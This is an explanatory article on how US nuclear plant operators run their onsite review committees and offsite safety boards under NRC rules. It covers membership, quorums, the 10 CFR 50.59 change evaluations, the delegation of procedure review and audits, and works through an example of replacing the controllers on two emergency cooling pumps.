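# Onsite and offsite safety review committees at US nuclear power plants

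## Who checks safety decisions at a US nuclear plant

Companies that run nuclear power plants in the United States have long had two safety review bodies of their own. The onsite committee is made up of plant managers, who review proposed changes and recent events and advise the plant manager. The offsite board, which usually includes some people from outside the company, advises the company's senior executives on how safely the plant is running and how well the onsite committee is working. Both bodies are part of a larger system of checks, most of which the company carries out itself.

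### The licensee and the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, writes their safety rules and inspects them. Before granting a licence, the NRC must determine that the applicant has the means to meet the agency's safety standards, agrees to observe them and will supply the technical information the agency needs. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, describes the licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, as "ultimately responsible for the safety of its activities". A licensee can give parts of its quality work to contractors, but it remains responsible for the result.

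The licensee's staff operate, maintain and modify the plant every day, while the NRC sets limits and inspects a sample of the work done within them. Many changes never go to the agency for approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the NRC's rules), a licensee may change the plant or its procedures without prior approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already covered by the plant's safety analysis, and the possibility of a new type of accident. The company applies the criteria itself. According to the NRC, they determine only whether the agency must review a change, and the company's engineers should already have concluded that the change is safe. If a change meets none of the criteria, the company's own reviewers may be the only people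 outside the project who examine it beforehand.

When a licensee breaks a rule, the NRC has three main sanctions. It can issue a notice of violation, which requires correction and normally a written reply. It can also impose a fine or issue an order, which can change, suspend or revoke the licence. From 2022 to 2024 the agency took 30 significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors, all of them notices without a fine. This is partly because the NRC does not normally fine a plant for violations that it grades through its routine inspection program. It keeps fines for cases such as wilful violations or ones with actual consequences.

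### Technical specifications and the quality assurance program

Two documents translate the licensee's general responsibility into particular duties, and they bind the company with different degrees of firmness.

The technical specifications are part of the operating licence. The governing regulation, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the government's online eCFR, lists what they must contain. The first category is safety limits, which are bounds on important process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the licensee must shut it down, find the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorisation before restarting. Limiting conditions for operation set the lowest level of working equipment with which the plant may run. If a required item fails, the operators must follow the remedial steps in the specifications or shut down. Further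 categories cover testing and inspection, and design features that matter to safety. The last category that applies to a running plant is administrative controls, which cover "organization and management, procedures, recordkeeping, review and audit, and reporting". The words "review and audit" are the closest the regulation comes to mentioning a safety committee.

To change a technical specification, the licensee must apply for a licence amendment. The NRC evaluates the safety of the proposal, and the licensee must wait for the amendment before making the change.

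A plant's quality assurance program is broader than its technical specifications and easier to change. The NRC defines quality assurance as all the planned and systematic actions needed to provide adequate confidence that safety equipment will perform satisfactorily in service. Each licensee describes its program in writing, and the description must address the 18 criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which include design control, purchasing, testing, corrective action and audits. Once the NRC has accepted the description, the licensee may revise it without prior approval unless the revision reduces its commitments. The difference matters for review committees because many licensees later moved their committee rules from the technical specifications to the quality assurance program.

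### The layers of checking

Line managers, who run the plant, are the first to check safety decisions. They know the plant's condition best and can stop a job or shut down the reactor as soon as they have a doubt. They are also responsible for the plant's output, so every delay they order counts against them on that measure.

On the onsite committee, managers from different departments review the same proposal. An operations manager may see a consequence that the engineers who designed a change missed, and the committee can raise it before the work starts, whereas an auditor or inspector often arrives afterwards. The committee's weakness is that its reviewers are colleagues with a shared interest in the plant's schedule.

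Members of the offsite board are less involved in the plant's daily work. They can follow its performance over months and years, compare it with what they have seen elsewhere, and take concerns to executives who outrank the plant manager. However, the board meets only occasionally and relies on the plant's own presentations for much of what it knows.

Quality assurance auditors are also part of the licensee's organisation, but Appendix B bars them from auditing work they are directly responsible for. They compare what people do with the written requirements, in more detail than a committee has time for. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.33, recommends that they audit the correction of safety-related deficiencies at least every six months, compliance with the technical specifications and the training and performance of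 staff at least every year, and all safety-related functions within two years. The auditors report their findings to management, which decides what to do about them.

All the people described so far work for the licensee or advise it at its request. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is outside the company but part of the industry. Nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial US nuclear plant is a member. Its evaluation teams include people on loan from other plants. The teams judge performance against standards of excellence that often exceed federal requirements, so they can criticise a weak practice that breaks no rule. The plant receives a written report and an overall numerical score.

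INPO relies on peer pressure and financial incentives, and cannot fine or close a plant. Its evaluation results affect members' insurance rates, because members have authorised it to share its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer they collectively own. If a company does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors, and INPO can ultimately suspend the company's membership.

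In the chapter it wrote for the NRC report, INPO calls itself independent in its evaluations, but its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of the companies it evaluates. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry is meant to widen the board's view. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, arguing that staff will speak frankly only if outsiders cannot use what they say. That may well be right, but confidentiality also prevents the public from judging how good the evaluations are. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, however, INPO undertakes to make sure the NRC finds out.

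NRC inspectors, some of them resident at the plants, are the only reviewers with legal authority. They also hear concerns that may never reach a company committee. The agency receives roughly 300 allegations of safety or regulatory problems a year, about 70 percent of them from current or former employees of licensees and their contractors. It has historically substantiated about one in five.

The NRC's baseline inspection program has one main procedure for quality assurance at operating plants, which covers how well the licensee finds and fixes its problems. Inspectors select particular issues and check whether the company missed a wider implication or a combination of small faults that together carry real risk. They leave other parts of the quality assurance program to supplemental inspections. If a review committee met on schedule and kept good minutes but asked weak questions, the NRC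 would therefore learn of this mainly through the problems the committee had let pass.

### Where the duty to keep review committees comes from

Neither of the two main regulations requires a licensee to set up a safety committee. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the technical specifications must provide for "review and audit", but the rule does not specify who should do the reviewing. Appendix B sets criteria for quality assurance and requires audits, but does not mention a safety review committee. A related rule, 10 CFR 50.34, requires an applicant for an operating licence to describe its managerial and administrative controls and explain how it will satisfy Appendix B. The NRC acknowledges that Appendix B is conceptual and has relied on standards written by industry committees for the detail.

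The relevant standard is ANSI N18.7, later renamed ANS-3.2. The foreword to its 2012 edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase*, recounts its history. Drafting began in 1969, before formal quality assurance requirements for plant operation existed, and most of the drafters had experience running reactors. The first edition came out in 1972. The NRC endorsed it together with a second, more general quality standard, which confused users. A 1976 revision put the material for operating plants into one document, which the NRC endorsed in Regulatory Guide 1.33.

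The guide accepts the 1976 standard as an adequate basis for complying with Appendix B, with some additions, two of which concern review. The standard called for an "independent review body" to examine changes to the technical specifications before the company put them into effect. The NRC moved that review earlier, before the company submits the proposal to the agency. Most of the standard's advice on reviews by the plant's own organisation used the verb "should", which marks a recommendation in such standards, but the NRC decided that nearly all of this advice was important enough to treat as if it read "shall".

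These texts differ in legal force. A regulation such as Appendix B binds every licensee within its scope, and only the NRC can change it, through rulemaking. A licence condition, including a technical specification, binds the company that holds the licence. A regulatory guide describes one method that the NRC staff will accept. The 1978 guide carries a notice that compliance is not required and that a company may propose another method. The American Nuclear Society describes use of its standard as "entirely voluntary".

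Requirements for review committees usually become binding when a company commits to following a voluntary standard written by an industry committee. If an applicant states in its quality assurance description that it conforms to Regulatory Guide 1.33, with no reservations, the NRC treats this as a commitment to meet the requirements of the 1976 standard, as the guide modifies them. Once the NRC accepts the description, it can enforce the commitment, and the company cannot weaken it without permission.

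This arrangement kept old text in use. The American Nuclear Society revised the standard in 1982, to include lessons from Three Mile Island, and again in 1988, 1994 and 2006, but the NRC endorsed none of those editions. Until the NRC endorsed the 2012 edition in June 2013, the approved model for reviewing safety at a running plant dated from 1976. Meanwhile, many companies obtained NRC acceptance for their own variations.

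The regulations above the standard may also change. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a streamlined set of quality assurance criteria that a company could choose in place of Appendix B, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal would also let licensees use numerical risk results to show that a change under 10 CFR 50.59 causes no more than a minimal increase in risk, and let those with an acceptable validation program change some analysis methods without the NRC review now required. That would leave more decisions to the company's own reviewers. The proposal was still not final in late October, when the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described that rule as the first major reactor rule change to become final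 under the executive order behind both. The phrase "review and audit" still appears in Part 53, a newer licensing route designed to suit a wider range of reactor technologies, according to the eCFR.

### Why the names differ

The regulations prescribe a function but not a committee, so each company has chosen its own titles. Applicants propose their own technical specifications and write their own quality assurance descriptions, and the names they used in those documents tended to stay. The word "board" does not indicate a committee's rank. A Station Review Board is a committee of plant managers, while a Company Nuclear Review Board is at a level above the plant.

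| Body | Wording in Regulatory Guide 1.33 | Names in use at plants |
|---|---|---|
| Onsite committee | "review activities of the onsite operating organization" | Plant Operations Review Committee (PORC); Station Review Board |
| Offsite board | "independent review body" | Nuclear Safety Review Board (NSRB); Company Nuclear Review Board |

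## Members, meetings and required reviews of the onsite committee

In the 1980s and 1990s, many plants' technical specifications contained the rules for their onsite committees. The rules followed a common outline, often with the same paragraph numbers, that covered function, composition, alternates, meeting frequency, quorum and duties. Companies differed on who should advise the plant manager. Peach Bottom and Limerick in Pennsylvania, South Texas, and FitzPatrick in New York illustrate the range.

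### Who sits on the committee

All four committees drew their regular members from the plant's own managers and specialists. None reserved a seat for an outside member, although FitzPatrick's could call in consultants when a problem needed expert advice.

South Texas had the smallest committee. According to a specification page from the NRC (1992), stamped 20 February, the plant manager appointed six people at manager level or equivalent to represent engineering, operations, chemistry, health physics (radiation protection), maintenance, and quality assurance or quality control. The plant manager could choose any member as chair except the one for quality assurance. This exclusion probably kept the department that audits the plant's work from leading decisions it would later audit.

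The specification that the NRC approved for Limerick, which dates from October 1995 or later, let the plant manager appoint nine members. Together, the members needed experience in eight areas, which included operations, instrumentation, radiation safety and planning but not quality assurance. The specification did not tie each seat to a department.

Peach Bottom assigned seats on its committee by job position. An undated specification from the Philadelphia Electric Company, with wording that fits the early 1980s, lists eleven positions: the station superintendent and an assistant, seven engineers with different responsibilities, the senior health physicist and a shift superintendent. FitzPatrick also assigned seats by position. New York Power Authority's *Proposed Technical Specification Changes Regarding PORC Membership and Review Responsibilities* (1994), an application to the NRC stamped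 17 June, sets out a committee of ten managers and supervisors.

Tying committee seats to specific jobs limits the plant manager's choice of members, at least formally. A manager who is tired of one member's objections cannot remove that member without moving them to another job. Under either method, though, the members advise someone who has considerable influence over their careers.

At Peach Bottom, the station superintendent chaired the committee that advised the superintendent. This arrangement fits the purpose for which some of these committees began. The New York Power Authority explained that it had set up FitzPatrick's committee, in line with the 1972 industry standard, to help the resident manager (its title for the plant manager) stay informed about conditions at the plant. A manager who wants to stay informed has good reason to chair the meeting, and can order action immediately.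 The arrangement is much weaker as a source of independent advice. Peach Bottom's specification had a procedure for disagreements between the committee and the superintendent, but to start it, the members would have had to oppose their superior in a meeting the superintendent was chairing.

FitzPatrick had the same arrangement until the New York Power Authority proposed to end it. The company argued that the resident manager's routine presence might influence the members, or seem to, and that without it they could follow their own judgement and present a collective recommendation. It proposed the general manager of operations as the new chair. This would have removed the most senior person from the meetings, but the new chair was also a line manager, and the operations manager, who presumably worked for the new chair, had a seat too. The change made the committee more independent of the plant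 manager but not of the people responsible for output.

### Quorums and alternates

Each of the four committees had to meet at least once a month, and its chair could call further meetings. A plant with a reactor down for refuelling and dozens of modifications under way would need its committee to meet far more often than that.

The specifications allowed up to two alternates to sit in for absent regular members at a meeting. They also set a quorum, the smallest number of people who could hold a valid meeting. Together, the two rules determined the minimum number of regular members present.

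| | Peach Bottom, early 1980s | South Texas, February 1992 | FitzPatrick, proposed June 1994 | Limerick, October 1995 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular members | 11, by post | 6, chosen by plant manager | 10, by post | 9, chosen by plant manager |
| Chair | Station superintendent | Member chosen by plant manager, not from quality assurance | General manager of operations | Member chosen by plant manager |
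| Who appoints alternates | Chair | Plant manager | Chair | Chair |
| Quorum | Chair and 4 others | Chair and 3 others | Chair and 5 others | Chair and 4 others |
| Limit on alternates | 2 taking part | 2 voting | 2 in the quorum | 2 voting |
| Fewest regular members in a quorum | 3 of 11 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Minimum meetings | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |

At South Texas a quorum was four people, two of whom could be alternates, so only two of the six regular members had to attend. If a simple majority decided, three votes would carry a recommendation at a meeting of four, and two of those votes could come from alternates. Peach Bottom required a larger quorum, but only three of its eleven regular members had to attend.

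A quorum also does little to ensure that the relevant expertise is present. Each South Texas member represented a different discipline, so a quorum of four could not cover all six. The quorum rule did not require the health physics member to attend when the committee discussed radiation monitors, or the maintenance member when it discussed a repair. The chair could postpone an item until the right person was available, but did not have to for the meeting to be valid.

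An alternate can be as good a reviewer as the regular member. An engineer who works on a pump every week, for example, may know more about it than the manager who normally attends. Without alternates, a committee would also sometimes hold up urgent safety work. But a junior alternate is less likely to contradict a general manager, and may not know that the committee has already turned down a similar proposal.

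FitzPatrick's existing rule barred more than two alternates from taking part in committee activities at any one time. The proposed replacement applied this limit only to the quorum. The New York Power Authority described the change as a clarification. Read literally, however, it would have let more alternates join any meeting that already had its six qualifying people.

### What the committee must review

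The early Peach Bottom list of required reviews is typical, and FitzPatrick's is similar. Both begin with proposals, which the committee examines before the plant acts on them.

Procedures are the written instructions for operating, testing and repairing the plant. At Peach Bottom, the committee reviewed every procedure that the technical specifications required, all changes to those procedures, and any other procedure that the station superintendent thought affected nuclear safety. It also reviewed proposed tests and experiments that affected safety. Even a test meant to show that a system works can create a hazard if it puts equipment into conditions that the plant's safety analysis didn't cover.

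The committee reviewed modifications to systems or equipment on the same basis. A new valve, a different relay setting or a rerouted pipe could qualify if it affected nuclear safety. The committee also reviewed proposed changes to the technical specifications, and FitzPatrick's list included changes to the rest of the operating licence. The NRC would examine those proposals too, but the committee could consider whether plant staff would be able to work with them.

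The committee recommended to the plant manager whether to approve each of these proposals. It also had to determine whether each one needed the NRC's permission first. Members might think a modification was safe but still find that it needed NRC approval, or they might oppose one that the company was free to make.

The second part of the list covers past events. When the plant violated its technical specifications, the committee itself investigated, wrote a report with recommendations to prevent a recurrence, and sent a copy to the offsite board. The committee's members knew the plant well, but their own departments might have caused the violation.

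The committee reviewed the events that a licensee must report to the NRC. If FitzPatrick exceeded one of its safety limits, its committee had to prepare a full investigative report on the circumstances leading up to the event, the effects on equipment and the corrective action. Peach Bottom's committee only reviewed the equivalent report.

The resident manager could order a special investigation at FitzPatrick, while at Peach Bottom the request came from the chair of the offsite board. Someone above the plant level could therefore direct Peach Bottom's onsite committee to examine a subject that its own chair might have preferred not to review.

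Both lists also include a general duty to review plant operations for potential safety hazards. No document or event triggers this review, so the members have to find their own subjects. It is probably the most valuable duty on the list and the easiest to neglect, because a committee can see which procedure changes on its agenda it hasn't reviewed but has no similar list of hazards to look for.

Plants added narrower subjects to the required reviews. FitzPatrick's committee reviewed the programs for packaging radioactive waste and calculating radiation doses beyond the site boundary. It had also reviewed the emergency and security plans every year, but the company used new NRC guidance in its 1994 application to move the requirements for those reviews from the technical specifications to the plans themselves.

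### The test in 10 CFR 50.59

Much of this work involves applying 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets a licensee make some changes without asking the NRC. The licensee compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, in which it describes the plant and analyses how the plant would respond to particular accidents and equipment failures. The licensee must keep that report up to date.

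A reviewer applies the rule in stages. If the proposal requires a change to the technical specifications, the company needs a licence amendment regardless of the other answers. If it does not, the reviewer checks whether it is a "change", which the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. Plants call this stage screening. Repainting a handrail, for example, would normally need no further review under the rule. A proposal that does affect a design function needs a written evaluation against eight criteria, and if it meets any of them, the company must obtain an amendment before making the change.

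The rule dates from 1962, and a 1968 revision changed some of its criteria. For decades afterwards, a proposal that met any of them was called an "unreviewed safety question", the phrase used in the Peach Bottom and FitzPatrick specifications. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) dropped the phrase and rewrote the criteria. The new criteria took effect in early 2001, after the NRC had issued its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

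| "Unreviewed safety question" if the proposal... | Licence amendment needed today if the proposal would... |
|---|---|
| may increase the probability of an accident already evaluated | cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of such an accident |
| may increase the probability of a malfunction of safety equipment already evaluated | cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of such a malfunction |
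| may increase the consequences of such an accident | cause more than a minimal increase in those consequences |
| may increase the consequences of such a malfunction | cause more than a minimal increase in those consequences |
| may create the possibility of an accident of a different type | create the possibility of an accident of a different type |
| may create the possibility of a malfunction of a different type | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result |
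| reduces the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification" | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| (same test as above) | depart from the analysis method described in the safety analysis report |

The most important change for a reviewer is in the first four rows. Under the old wording, a proposal had to go to the NRC if it might cause an increase of any size. Now the company can go ahead if the increase is no more than minimal. The last two rows replace a test that depended on finding the right "margin of safety" in the supporting text of a technical specification.

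The NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it confused people about the purpose of the evaluation. The term sounds like a finding that something may be unsafe, but the evaluation determines only whether the NRC must approve a change before the plant makes it.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to allow numerical risk results for the first two criteria only. Under its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, these results would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The usual measures are the frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant would need a model that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application and that fully covered the proposed change. It would also have to maintain its safety margins and layers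 of protection. A committee reviewing an evaluation that uses these results would need at least one member who could tell whether the model accurately represented the equipment.

### A modification from package to recommendation

Suppose a plant follows the Peach Bottom committee rules in the NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1992) and applies today's eight criteria. Two of its emergency cooling pumps each have their own ageing analogue controller, and its engineers want to replace both controllers with digital ones that run identical software.

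The design engineer puts together a package with the drawings, the reasons for the replacement, a test plan, the procedures that will need to be revised, and the relevant passages of the safety analysis report. According to those passages, if one pump failed, the other could cool the reactor by itself.

The engineer next screens the modification. The technical specifications do not mention the type of controller, so the company does not need an amendment on that ground. But the replacement changes how the plant controls a safety function, so the engineer has to write a full evaluation. The manufacturer's tests show that the digital controllers fail less often than the old ones. The engineer concludes that a malfunction will become less likely and that the modification meets none of the eight criteria. The package recommends installing the controllers during the next refuelling shutdown.

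The technical specifications cover who must attend a committee meeting but not how members receive their papers. FitzPatrick's specification, for example, leaves the conduct of the committee to the plant's administrative procedures. In this case the committee's secretary circulates the package a week before the meeting. The instrument and control engineer reads the software description closely. Two other members have time to read only the summary and will rely on what the design engineer tells them at the meeting.

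A quorum is the chair and four members or their alternates. For example, a meeting with the chair, three regular members and an alternate for the maintenance engineer exactly meets the quorum.

The design engineer presents the failure rates. The instrument and control engineer asks whether a single software fault could stop both pumps. The design engineer replies that such a fault is very unlikely. This is a reasonable answer to the second criterion, which concerns the likelihood of a malfunction, but the sixth concerns its result. The safety analysis covers the loss of one pump, and a fault common to both controllers could stop both at once. The operations member adds that the operators' procedures assume one pump will still be running.

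The committee has found that the evaluation treated the digital controllers one at a time and missed a way they could fail together. This finding doesn't depend on showing that the controllers are a bad idea, and they may well be an improvement.

Neither the 1992 Peach Bottom text nor FitzPatrick's specifies the majority needed for a recommendation, so this plant follows its own procedures, which require a simple majority. Four people vote to recommend disapproval of the package as it stands. The alternate, who has heard from the maintenance department how often the old controllers break, votes to approve it.

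The Peach Bottom rules require the committee to put both its recommendation and its finding under 10 CFR 50.59 in writing. The committee therefore writes to the plant manager, recommending disapproval and stating that the modification needs NRC approval because it creates the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety analysis. The committee also suggests that the engineers could choose a different type of controller for one of the pumps and write a new evaluation, or that the company could apply for a licence amendment.

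The plant manager makes the decision, and if it goes against the committee, a senior executive and the offsite board must be told of the disagreement. The NRC explained in 1999 that a company applying for an amendment may install and test a modification while it waits for approval, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The company does so at its own risk, because the NRC may still refuse to let it use the modification.

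If the engineers choose two different controllers and the new evaluation meets none of the criteria, the plant manager can approve the work without contacting the NRC. The company must keep the written evaluation until the plant's licence ends. It must also send the NRC a summary in a report due at least every 24 months, so the agency might learn of the change nearly two years after the pumps went back into service.

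### Handing procedure review to the line organisations

A modification like this one deserves an hour of several managers' time, but most procedure changes do not. A plant has a great many procedures, and its staff constantly revise them to correct a part number, reorder two steps or account for new equipment. Under FitzPatrick's existing rules, the committee had to review all procedures affecting nuclear safety and all changes to them, and the resident manager had to approve each one.

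Two members of the plant's management could immediately approve a temporary change to a procedure if it did not alter the procedure's intent and at least one of them held a senior reactor operator's licence, the NRC qualification for supervising the controls. The committee then had to review the change within 14 days.

In its 1994 application, the New York Power Authority asked to pass part of this work to the line organisations, the departments that write and use the procedures. Two technical reviewers who knew the subject would check each new procedure or change for accuracy and completeness, and decide whether another department should review it. A qualified safety reviewer would screen it under 10 CFR 50.59 by answering written questions. If the answers showed that a full safety or environmental evaluation was unnecessary, the manager who owned the procedure could approve it without committee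 review. If an evaluation was necessary, the committee would review that evaluation before the manager gave final approval. The committee would review every change to the waste packaging program and the offsite dose manual.

The company argued that committee members would have more time for matters that affect safety if they did not also have to correct routine paperwork. The people closest to a procedure are also more likely to spot a wrong valve number than a group of senior managers reviewing many documents in one sitting. The company pointed out that its plan would make the technical specifications more detailed by adding qualifications for reviewers and a fixed sequence of checks.

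The argument is good, but the company supported it only with a description of the new process. The application has no figures on how many procedures the committee reviewed in a year, how long the reviews took, or how often the committee found a mistake that the department had missed. Delegation would sacrifice very little if the committee almost never found such mistakes, but if it found one in every fifty procedures, the company would be giving up a useful check and would need to know whether the new reviewers could catch as many.

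Under the plan, other departments no longer review changes that the safety reviewer screens out. A chemistry procedure can affect operations in a way that a chemist might not think of. An operations manager used to read every such procedure, but now a technical reviewer from the chemistry department must first realise that operations should see it. If a change is wrongly screened out, the mistake is also hard to detect afterwards, because the committee that might have noticed it does not see the procedure.

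The application allowed a technical reviewer to act as the safety reviewer too, if qualified for both jobs, so two people could complete all three reviews before the procedure's owner signed. Because department managers would choose the technical reviewers, the same part of the organisation could write, review, screen and approve a procedure.

Peach Bottom had already obtained a similar arrangement in May 1992, nearly two years after applying for it, with some protections that the FitzPatrick text lacked. The station qualified reviewer could not be the person who wrote the procedure, but could come from the same organisation. The chair of the onsite committee, rather than the department, approved the reviewers. The superintendent responsible for the procedure decided whether it needed a full evaluation, so a second person signed off on the screening decision. The committee still reviewed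 administrative procedures, which govern the plant's work in general. It could also choose to review any new procedure or change without waiting for the delegated reviewers.

The last of these protections takes very little effort. If the committee can call in any procedure, it can sample those that reviewers have screened out and check whether the reviewers are making good decisions. The Peach Bottom rule allowed such checks but did not require them, so a busy committee might never do them.

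By 1999 FitzPatrick was screening its procedures in much the way its 1994 application had described, and the committee reviewed those that needed a full safety or environmental evaluation. But it still had to review every change to the fire protection program. The NRC's *Relaxation of the Technical Specification Requirements for PORC Review of Fire Protection* (1999) announced that on 12 April the agency had removed this duty, which it considered an unnecessary burden. The plant's licence already prohibited changes that would harm its ability to shut down safely in a fire, 10 CFR 50.59 applied to the program, and the offsite board had to inspect and audit it.

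The committee had acquired this duty when FitzPatrick removed its fire protection requirements from the technical specifications, under NRC guidance from 1988. Committee review had partly replaced the stricter control of a licence requirement, and now the plant could drop most of that review too. The NRC invited other licensees to request the same relief if they showed that their remaining controls would keep the fire protection program effective.

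## Members, outsiders and required reviews of the offsite board

An offsite board reviews many of the same subjects as the onsite committee, but it sees many decisions only after the plant has acted on them. In 1999, the NRC stopped requiring FitzPatrick's onsite committee to review every change to the fire protection program, but the plant's offsite board still had to inspect and audit that program.

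"Offsite" means away from the plant, so a board made up entirely of engineers and managers from the company's head office could satisfy the usual rules. Companies have nevertheless brought in members from outside the company, often retired executives of other nuclear operators.

### Size, quorum and expertise

The 1976 industry standard, ANSI N18.7, has a section on independent review. Under NRC guidance, licensing staff were to judge an applicant's arrangements against that section and the reviewers' qualifications against ANS-3.1, a related standard. Companies then wrote their own rules. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, which ran plants in Maryland and New York, included a full set in its *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy*, which probably dates from 2013.

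Constellation's board had to have at least five members and meet at least once every six months. The chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of all the company's plants, appointed the chair. The chair appointed the other members and picked a vice chair from them. At a new plant, the board had to be working at least a year before the first fuel went into the reactor, giving it time to comment on the preparations.

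Two limits kept line managers from controlling the board. Fewer than half of its members could belong to the plant's own operating organisation, and fewer than half of the quorum could have line responsibility for operating any of the company's plants. The quorum was a majority of the regular members, including the chair or vice chair, so a board of five could meet with three people, only one of whom could be a line manager.

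The membership limit alone would let a company give two seats to managers of the plant under review and three to managers of its sister plants, who work under similar schedules and for the same executive. Under the quorum limit, that board could never form a valid quorum. Neither limit applies to head-office staff who do not run a plant, such as a licensing manager, although their departments depend on the same company's income.

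Constellation had to name alternates in advance and could use them only when a member had a legitimate reason to be absent. Continuity matters more on a board than on a monthly committee because a board member who misses one of two meetings a year may go twelve months without discussing the plant with the others.

The company's reviewers also had to be competent, as a group, in twelve fields. Many of these, such as operations, chemistry, radiation safety, and instrumentation and control, are also covered by the onsite committees. The list adds metallurgy and nondestructive testing, which means finding flaws in metal without damaging it. Specialists in these two fields deal with slow deterioration in vessels and pipes, which managers can easily overlook while deciding on the week's repairs. The list also includes training and emergency planning.

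One person could count for several fields. On a board of five, each member would have to cover more than two on average. The company could call in consultants to fill gaps, but as with the onsite committees, the quorum rule did not require the relevant specialist to attend.

### What the board must review

The NRC's *Administrative Controls* (1994), a page from the technical specifications of the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut, lists in detail the matters that the plant's board had to review. Much of the list overlaps with the usual duties of an onsite committee.

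| Matter for the Millstone 3 board | What an onsite committee usually does with it | What the board contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safety evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59 | Recommends approval and finds that the plant need not ask the NRC | A second look, after the decision |
| Proposed changes, tests and experiments that involve an unreviewed safety question | Reviews them | A second look, before the plant acts |
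| Proposed changes to the operating licence and sections 1 to 5 of the technical specifications | Reviews them | A second look, before the change |
| Violations of regulations, licence requirements and internal procedures that matter to nuclear safety | Investigates violations of the technical specifications | A second look at some, a first look at others |
| Events that the plant must report to the NRC | Reviews them | A second look |
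| Significant abnormal performance of equipment | May examine it under a general duty to look for hazards | Largely its own review |
| Signs of a significant, unexpected deficiency in design or operation | May examine them under the same duty | Largely its own review |
| The onsite committee's minutes and reports | Writes them | A check on the committee itself |

The safety evaluations are probably the most important items that the offsite board reviews after the onsite committee. When the onsite committee found that a change did not need NRC approval, the Millstone board had to verify that finding. By then the new equipment might already be running, so a mistake could leave the company operating with a change it should have submitted to the NRC. A board that finds such a mistake can still ask how the committee missed it and whether it has made the same mistake elsewhere.

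The board's review of completed safety evaluations misses every change that an engineer screens out under 10 CFR 50.59, because those changes never get a full evaluation. If the company has also handed procedure review to its departments, as Peach Bottom did in 1992, the changes may not appear in the onsite committee's minutes either. The board would have to ask for a sample of screened-out changes, which the Millstone list did not require.

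The list also omitted section 6 of the technical specifications, which contained the administrative controls, including the rules for the board. It covered changes only to sections 1 to 5. Read literally, it gave the board no specific duty to comment if the company proposed to reduce the board's own work. However, the list did include changes to the operating licence, which, read broadly, would cover section 6.

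Constellation Energy Nuclear Group described its board's duties more generally. When the board reviewed an event, it had to consider the results of any investigation and the recommendations for preventing a repeat. It was also supposed to check whether the organisation responded adequately when performance got worse. One stated purpose of the company's independent reviews was to "detect trends that may not be apparent to a day-to-day observer".

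An offsite board can spot patterns that an onsite committee has difficulty seeing. Suppose four valves in different systems leak over two years. The onsite committee reviews each leak when it happens and agrees on a repair. A board member who reads two years of reports together may notice that all four valves had seals from the same supplier. The committee could have missed this even if each of its decisions was right, because it reviewed the leaks separately.

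### Audits under the board

The offsite board also oversees audits, which an onsite committee normally does not do. The company's quality assurance staff can do the detailed auditing, while the board makes sure that the audits cover the right subjects and considers the findings.

At Millstone 3, the audits had to cover compliance, staff performance and the correction of deficiencies at the intervals the NRC recommended in Regulatory Guide 1.33. The board or the executive vice president in charge of nuclear operations could add any other area of plant operation they considered appropriate.

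Constellation's list was longer than Millstone's, with looser audit intervals. It covered the Millstone subjects plus fire protection, environmental monitoring, waste packaging and the calculation of offsite radiation doses. The company had to audit everything on the list within two years, and was supposed to audit more often where performance was weaker or the subject mattered more to safety. Most audits had a 90-day grace period, but a late audit did not postpone the next one. If an audit was due on 15 June and the company finished it on 13 August, the next was still due on 15 June two years later.

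The difference matters most for the correction of deficiencies, which the Millstone rule required the company to audit every six months. A board that met every six months could expect a new audit at each meeting. Under the minimum Constellation schedule, it might receive one at only one meeting in four. Between audits, it would have to rely more on what the plant's managers told it about their own progress.

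Constellation's board also had to review the quality assurance program at each site at least once every two years. Board members did this themselves, through an audit or an equivalent review. This is useful because the quality assurance department and the plants were under the same chief nuclear officer. The company also had an independent organisation evaluate its auditing and monitoring every two years.

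### A visit to the plant

These rules require meetings, reviews and records, but let the board decide how to conduct a visit. Constellation let its board delegate work to subcommittees, as long as they reported their results to the full board. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has also used subcommittees. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, wrote in a 2026 biography that one of its board members had chaired a subcommittee on maintenance and work management for the authority's nuclear sites.

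In the earlier example of the two emergency cooling pumps, the plant has followed the onsite committee's suggestion and installed two different digital controllers, a change that did not need NRC approval. The offsite board might review the change when it arrives four months later for a three-day visit.

Two weeks before a board meeting, the plant sends the members the onsite committee's minutes, completed safety evaluations, reports of recent events, audit results and charts of overdue maintenance. It also sends a list of the board's earlier recommendations and what the plant has done about them. The material is several hundred pages long, so the chair divides it among subcommittees for operations, maintenance and engineering.

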